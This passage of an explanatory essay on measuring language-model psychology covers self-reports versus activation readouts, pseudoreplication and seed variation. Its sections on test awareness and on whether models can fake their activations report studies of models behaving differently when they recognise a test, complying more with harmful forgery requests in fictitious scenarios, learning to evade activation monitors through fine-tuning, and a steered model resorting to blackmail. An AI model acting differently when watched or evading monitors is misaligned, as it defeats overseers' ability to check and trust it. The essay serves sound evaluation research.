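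Martorell and Bianchi list several limits. All the conversations were in English with a simulated user, each question had only one wording, and the models ran in a compressed 4-bit format. The probes may measure the feeling a reply expresses rather than a state independent of the conversation. The models were also small by current standards. The shift caused by the question was slightly smaller in larger models, but the link between the ratings and the Prior scores didn't improve with size.

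These results count against self-reports much more than against readouts. A researcher who wants to know a model's state during a conversation can take a readout from its ordinary replies without affecting that state, while the model's self-rating mostly reflects what happens after someone asks for it.

### Models that recognise a test

Some situations that researchers care about rarely come up in ordinary work. For example, very few users tell a model that they are about to replace it while leaving evidence of an affair in its inbox. To see what a model does in such a situation, researchers have to stage it, and the staged scenario becomes part of the model's input. That scenario might change what is measured even if reading the activations does not.

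Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, compare test awareness in models with the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone is observing them. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, such as two requests for a misleading post about vaccines, one mentioning a plausible website and the other an obviously fictitious one. Three open models reasoned in writing before answering, and another model marked passages that raised the possibility of a test. Abdelnabi and Salem then trained probes that distinguished these passages from ordinary reasoning with 93% to 95% accuracy.

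The probe's accuracy isn't good evidence of a hidden state. *PRISM* (2026) describes a check on the data for one of the models, Qwen3-32B. A classifier given only the list of words in each passage scored 96.5%, against the probe's 95.1%, and relied mostly on words such as "test" and "hypothetical".

Abdelnabi and Salem also used the probes to steer the models, by adding the direction to some of the weights instead of to the activations. This clearly changed how often the models wrote about being tested. In the model QwQ-32B, the share of responses that did so rose from 18% to 58% with a push towards awareness and fell to under 1% with a push away from it. The researchers then asked the models to forge documents with a software tool, either for a real university such as Stanford or for "Test University". The table gives the percentage of requests that each model carried out:

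| Model | University | No steering | Away from awareness | Towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| QwQ | Fictitious | 69.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 | Fictitious | 37.5 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0 | 9.3 | 27.5 |
| Distill-Qwen | Fictitious | 20.8 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

Without any steering, all three models were much more willing to forge a document for a fictitious university than for a real one. This difference is the clearest sign of reactivity in the study because it depends only on the wording of the request. A safety test full of made-up names could make a model look more dangerous than it is, although the greater willingness might also be a reasonable response if a fake transcript from a university that doesn't exist does less harm.

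The steering results are harder to interpret. QwQ and Distill-Qwen forged more documents when pushed towards awareness of being tested and fewer when pushed away from it. Qwen3 forged far more when pushed away and slightly more when pushed towards it. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that thoughts about being tested had been restraining Qwen3. But they allowed pushes away from awareness to be up to five times as strong as pushes towards it, and a strong push in any direction might weaken a model's refusals. *PRISM* treats the steering effect as a separate claim that a matched control would test. Abdelnabi and Salem also found no significant change in how often the models carried out harmful requests on two other sets of prompts, perhaps because another model had to judge long, partly compliant answers.

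A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it in what it writes. As described earlier, the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of recognition in several sets of tests where the model never mentioned being tested. Among these tests, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions such as deleting important files. The figure was under 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data for training.

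More realistic prompts may make models less likely to recognize a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts in 11 sets of tests. One exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a chatty message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Signs that the model recognized a test were no more common after rewriting in any of the 11 sets, and were less common in some, though several of the differences could be due to chance. The problem also occurs in other models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could detect recognition of a test in every model examined, that the models' outputs expressed this recognition only partly, and that post-training made it sharper.

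Readouts can help researchers notice when a model reacts to a test, though they can't prevent the reaction. A researcher who measures caution in a staged scenario could compare runs with and without signs that the model recognised the test, and compare both with ordinary use. If the caution score is high only when the model seems to have recognised the test, it is weak evidence of how cautious the model will be with real customers.

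### Can a model fake its activations?

People fake an IAT by pressing keys more slowly, but a model would have to change its activations to fake a readout. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They borrowed a method from neurofeedback, in which people see a score based on their brain activity and learn to raise or lower it.

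The researchers gave Llama and Qwen models up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour. Each sentence had a label, 0 or 1, based on where the model's own activations for it fell along a chosen direction. They then asked the model to imitate one of the labels. When the model could write its own sentence, its activations moved towards the requested label, especially along a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. They moved much less when the researchers supplied a random sentence instead. The effects tended to be larger in later layers and in larger models.

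*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) objects that a model can succeed in the first task without any access to its activations. If "I returned the wallet" gets a 1 and "I kept the wallet" gets a 0, the model only has to write another sentence about honest behavior, which a person could also do. The paper proposes a stricter test, in which the model has to repeat one fixed sentence and sees only a score.

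In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test with 42 readouts. They scaled each readout so that 100 points covered the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of its values on a reference set of sentences. To allow for drift over a long conversation, they compared every session with others in which the model saw random scores.

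Five models wrote their own sentences over 20 turns to try to move their readouts in a requested direction. Gemma-4-31B moved its readouts by 24 points in that direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three hardly moved theirs. But Gemma and Qwen were about as good at moving other models' readouts, even though they couldn't have had access to those models' activations, so they had apparently learned from the scores which sentences worked.

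When the sentence was fixed, seven of ten models showed no control over the readout. In the other three, the readouts after instructions to raise and to lower the score differed by at most 2 points. That is about 0.09 standard deviations if the reference scores follow a normal distribution, compared with about 1.7 standard deviations between the people faking high and low extraversion.

The comparison is a little unfair to people, who could choose when to press the keys, much as Gemma could choose its sentences. But a model that raises its morality score by writing more moral sentences has also changed what it does, so the readout isn't wrong about those sentences. For a developer who uses a readout as a monitor, the greater concern is a model that writes the same harmful text with a different score. On this evidence, instructions and feedback alone give current open models very little ability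 to change their scores this way. Training is a more serious threat. Baldelli and colleagues note that fine-tuning can teach a model to evade monitors of its activations, so training against a readout can make the readout uninformative.

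## Are many copies of a model many subjects?

A psychologist who shows someone a film about prejudice can't find out how the same person would have behaved without it. Showing the film to half of a group gives an average effect, which may differ from the effect on any one person. A researcher who has a language model's weights can load them twice, intervene in one copy and leave the other alone. Apart from rounding and random sampling, any difference between the copies' replies comes from the intervention.

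Copies of a model don't get tired or remember earlier trials, so a researcher can steer the model at fifty strengths and draw a complete dose–response curve of how much the behaviour changes at each one. With enough computing power, the researcher can also repeat the experiment on every component of the model.

### An experiment on every neuron

Joshua Fonseca Rivera's Neuron Persona Library is an example of such a search. The small model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in total. Each neuron has its own fixed direction and adds some multiple of it to the activations. The experiment pushed one neuron at a time by steering along that direction:

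new h = h ± α × r × v

As before, v is the direction and α is the strength, while r is the typical length of the activations at that layer. The model answered "Who are you?" with each neuron pushed first up and then down. The first attempt used a strength of 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, the strength dropped to 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5. The library kept the coherent reply produced at the highest strength.

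This took 1,891,603 replies, including retries. The model normally describes itself as Qwen, developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies (3.9%), it described itself as someone or something other than an AI. For example, it described itself as a smallpox virus when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up.

Nobody could do anything similar with a human brain, but the results have limits. The model answered only one question, and a neuron that gives it the identity of a smallpox virus there may do something different in a conversation about cooking. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies, and no human has checked its labels. The pushes were also very large. A strength of 1.25 adds a vector longer than the activations, whereas the "desperate" vector made Claude resort to blackmail far more often at a strength of 0.05. The search tried weaker pushes only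 when stronger ones produced nonsense, so it doesn't show how each neuron's effect changes with strength. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions would help show how many of the new identities depend on the particular neuron.

In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen tried the method on Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, starting with 400 of its roughly 548,000 neurons. Talkie's replies often present it as a historical person or give it a profession, even when no neurons have been pushed. A count of human identities therefore means something different for Talkie than for Qwen. Breen treats a surprising reply as a lead to follow up, not as confirmation of a stable identity. The Qwen search covered every neuron, but in only one model.

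### A thousand runs of one model

Suppose a researcher wants to know how cautious language models are in general, and gives one model a caution test 1,000 times. The scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the average is 10/√1,000, or about 0.3, so the researcher knows this model's average precisely. Another 9,000 runs would reduce the standard error to 0.1, but they wouldn't show whether the next model would average 45 or 75.

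Now suppose that the averages of different models have a standard deviation of 15. If the researcher tests m randomly chosen models n times each, the standard error for the average of all models is

√(15²/m + 10²/(m × n))

The same 1,000 runs then give very different results:

| Models | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1 |

Reporting the standard error of 0.3 as if it applied to language models in general would be pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of treating 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 participants, which makes the confidence intervals much too narrow.

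The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, explains that a study of how consistently one model answers can count each independent run as a unit. In a comparison between models, 20 runs of one model provide a single data point, their average. If a study compares fewer than five models, Lin recommends treating the results as a description of those models only.

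*GYROval* (2026) uses a formula from survey research, the design effect, to show how much information repeated measurements lose:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here ρ is the share of the variance that lies between models. In the example it is 225/325, or 0.69. For five models with 200 runs each, the design effect is about 139, so the 1,000 scores carry only about as much information as one score from each of seven models. *GYROval* also reports that with 11 to 20 models, a significance test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Studies of readouts often use fewer than 11 models. Martorell and Bianchi tested eight, and *The Assistant Axis* covered three.

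Research on one model can still be very useful. A company that offers a single model to millions of customers may not care how other models behave. It does need to sample a range of situations, because 1,000 runs of one prompt are pseudoreplication if the claim is about everything customers ask.

### Traits that come from differences between people

Psychologists found the Big Five by studying how people differ. People who say they talk a lot at parties also tend to say they make friends easily. Factor analysis, a method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, puts both under extraversion. If everyone gave the same answers, the method would have nothing to group.

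A pattern found across people need not hold within any one of them. Skilled typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, so across people, speed goes with fewer mistakes. But when one typist speeds up, they make more mistakes. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that a factor found by comparing people doesn't show that anything like it operates inside each person. Peter Molenaar argued a year later that the structure found across people matches the structure within a person only under strict conditions, including that the same process operates in everyone and doesn't change over time.

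Researchers studying language models have plenty of data from each individual but few individuals. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they gave a Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Repeated runs without personas varied too little for factor analysis, so the researchers had each model answer as 100 different personas. None of the models reproduced the clean five-factor structure found in people. Newer models present the same difficulty. Even a perfect Big Five structure across the personas would have shown only that the model, like a good novelist, knows how people's traits go together.

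*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* compared 56 models with 20,993 people. Its questionnaire includes reversed items, so an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". The average answers to these two kinds of item correlated at −.82 among people but +.68 among models, meaning that models that gave high numbers to one kind also tended to give high numbers to the other.

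The researchers estimated the trait separately from this response bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, the trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the answers to the worrying items and the calm ones, and the bias is the average answer minus the midpoint. A person who answers 5 to the worrying items and 1 to the calm ones has a trait estimate of 3 + (5 − 1)/2 = 5 and a bias of (5 + 1)/2 − 3 = 0. A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 1. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. It was weaker in more capable models but didn't disappear. On a questionnaire without reversed items, a model's tendency to choose high numbers would look like a trait.

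Questionnaires written for humans may contain the wrong questions for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes 300 new items about model behaviors, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, but the factor analysis weighted the runs so that each model counted as one subject. The analysis produced five factors (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity), none of which clearly matched a Big Five trait.

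This design avoids pseudoreplication, and the factors mostly remained when the researcher left out each of the 17 developers in turn, although verbosity changed a lot without OpenAI's four models. However, the models' self-reports correlated at only .09 on average with human ratings of their behaviour. The study therefore found an orderly pattern in how models describe themselves, but not necessarily in how they act. The pattern also comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show that a single model's answers would vary along the same five dimensions from one situation to another.

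The relationship between self-report and behaviour can differ from one model to the next. In their study of specific intentions, Kocielnik and colleagues calculated this correlation separately within each of 11 models, using about 54 settings per model. When both measures came from the same conversation, the average correlation across all models and tasks was .25, but it was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average would be a poor guide to either model. On the honesty task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved less honestly in settings where it expressed a more favourable attitude to honesty.

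Models do seem to have some individuality. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) collected 74.9 million ratings from ten open models, which scored more than 100,000 words on 14 scales such as arousal and morality. It split each rating into four parts: the rating all models share (all might rate "thunder" as exciting), a model's general tendency (one might rate every word highly), a model's distinctive reaction to particular words (one might rate "thunder" in particular as more exciting than the others do), and random variation between repeated runs. Distinctive reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly a word suggests a gender.

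A model's distinctive reactions on one scale were easier to predict from its own reactions on the other 13 scales than from those of other models. This is good evidence that the ten models differ in more than response bias. It doesn't show which broad traits they differ on, or whether the differences affect their behaviour in conversation. Ten models are also too few to find the main ways in which language models differ, even with millions of ratings.

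### Which population does a trait describe?

A psychologist who says that someone is more extraverted than 80% of people usually has a human population in mind. For models, the comparison is less obvious. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers sometimes treat a model as an individual and sometimes as a population, often without a stated reason. Each kind of claim needs a different kind of sample:

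| Claim | What researchers need many of |
|---|---|
| How this model answers this prompt | Runs |
| How this model behaves in ordinary use | Prompts and situations |
| How the characters this model plays differ | Personas |
| What this training method produces | Training runs |
| How a product behaves over several years | Checkpoints or released versions |
| How language models differ in general | Separately developed model families |

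A product's name can cover several individuals. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured 40 personality traits in successive models from three families and recorded the largest difference on each trait between any two models in a family. That difference averaged 0.26 for ChatGPT models and 0.13 each for Gemini and Anthropic's models, although the ChatGPT models were released closer together. A trait score for "ChatGPT" from one year may therefore not apply to the next.

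Sampling model families is hard because many models are related. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them built from a small number of pretrained ones. Adding a hundred versions of the same Llama model to a study may be closer to testing a hundred identical twins than a hundred strangers. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and developers copy one another's methods. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that individual models are not independent of one another. If twenty models share a trait, they may all have acquired it from one widely used dataset rather than developing it separately.

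### Training the same model again

Researchers can also retrain a model with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training text. If a trait differs greatly between such runs, it belongs to a particular set of weights and not to the training method.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model that had gone wrong during training. But the runs often chose different answers. Their agreement on individual questions was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, this would mean the same answer about 62.5% of the time. Two runs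 can thus have the same overall score and still disagree on more than a third of the questions.

Measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found moderate variation in cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed, when researchers fine-tuned a model on the same instructions with three seeds. Scores averaged over the seeds correlated strongly with those of the original fine-tuned model. This suggests that pretraining and the instruction data determine much of the pattern and that chance affects the details.

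Differences between training runs can be large enough to change a study's conclusion. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes researchers who had compared training recipes by running each one once. When they repeated a recipe with new seeds, the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar, which covers sampling error but not differences between training runs. Some of the effects they had reported were smaller than this variation. The same problem could arise if someone trains one model to be warmer and finds that its score differs by 3 points from that of one ordinary model. If retraining the ordinary model with a new seed can move its score by 4 points, the 3-point difference is weak evidence that the warmth training had an effect.

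Most of these models are far smaller than the ones people use. Nobody retrains a leading commercial model ten times to see how its personality varies, so each large model is in practice a single case. That makes it hard to say whether a trait of Claude or Gemini came from its developer's choices or from chance.

### Moving a readout to another model

Even when two training runs produce models that behave alike, a readout from one may fail on the other. In the example from the beginning, the warm answers had average activations of (6, 3) and the cold ones (3, −1), and the warmth direction was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a second model represents everything in the same way, except that the whole pattern is rotated by 90 degrees. Its warm average is then (−3, 6) and its cold average is (1, 3). The old direction gives

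warm: −3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 3.0

cold: 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.0

The readout no longer separates warm answers from cold ones. If the researcher subtracts the second model's own averages, the new direction is (−0.8, 0.6), and the scores are 6.0 and 1.0, as in the first model. Training does not force two models to use the same coordinates. For the same reason, neuron 271 of layer 7 in another model would probably be unrelated to smallpox.

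*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar problem in real models. The researchers built directions for sentiment, names and large numbers in one run of the small model Pythia-70m and added them, unchanged, to runs with other seeds. They found that the directions moved the other runs' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as far as the original run's. The larger change may come from disrupting a model the direction wasn't made for, rather than from a stronger effect on sentiment.

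Training runs can still have a lot in common internally. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four models trained with different seeds. van der Wal and colleagues fitted new probes to each of their runs, and these probes recovered information such as parts of speech and sentiment about equally well across seeds. Both results are compatible with the failure of fixed directions, because the models may represent much the same information even though researchers have to find it again in each one.

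Related models are a partial exception. *The Assistant Axis* found that directions from a post-trained model also worked on its pretrained version, presumably because post-training starts from the same weights and makes limited changes to them. A developer who updates a model could try the old direction first, but should check it against a newly fitted one.

When a developer refits a direction to a new model, the evidence that the old direction measured warmth doesn't carry over. The new direction may be sensitive to cheerfulness instead, and its scores may have a different range. A cutoff of 5 may have identified unusually warm answers in the old model, but the developer needs new reference answers to choose a cutoff for the new model, and new tests of whether high scores still predict warm behaviour.
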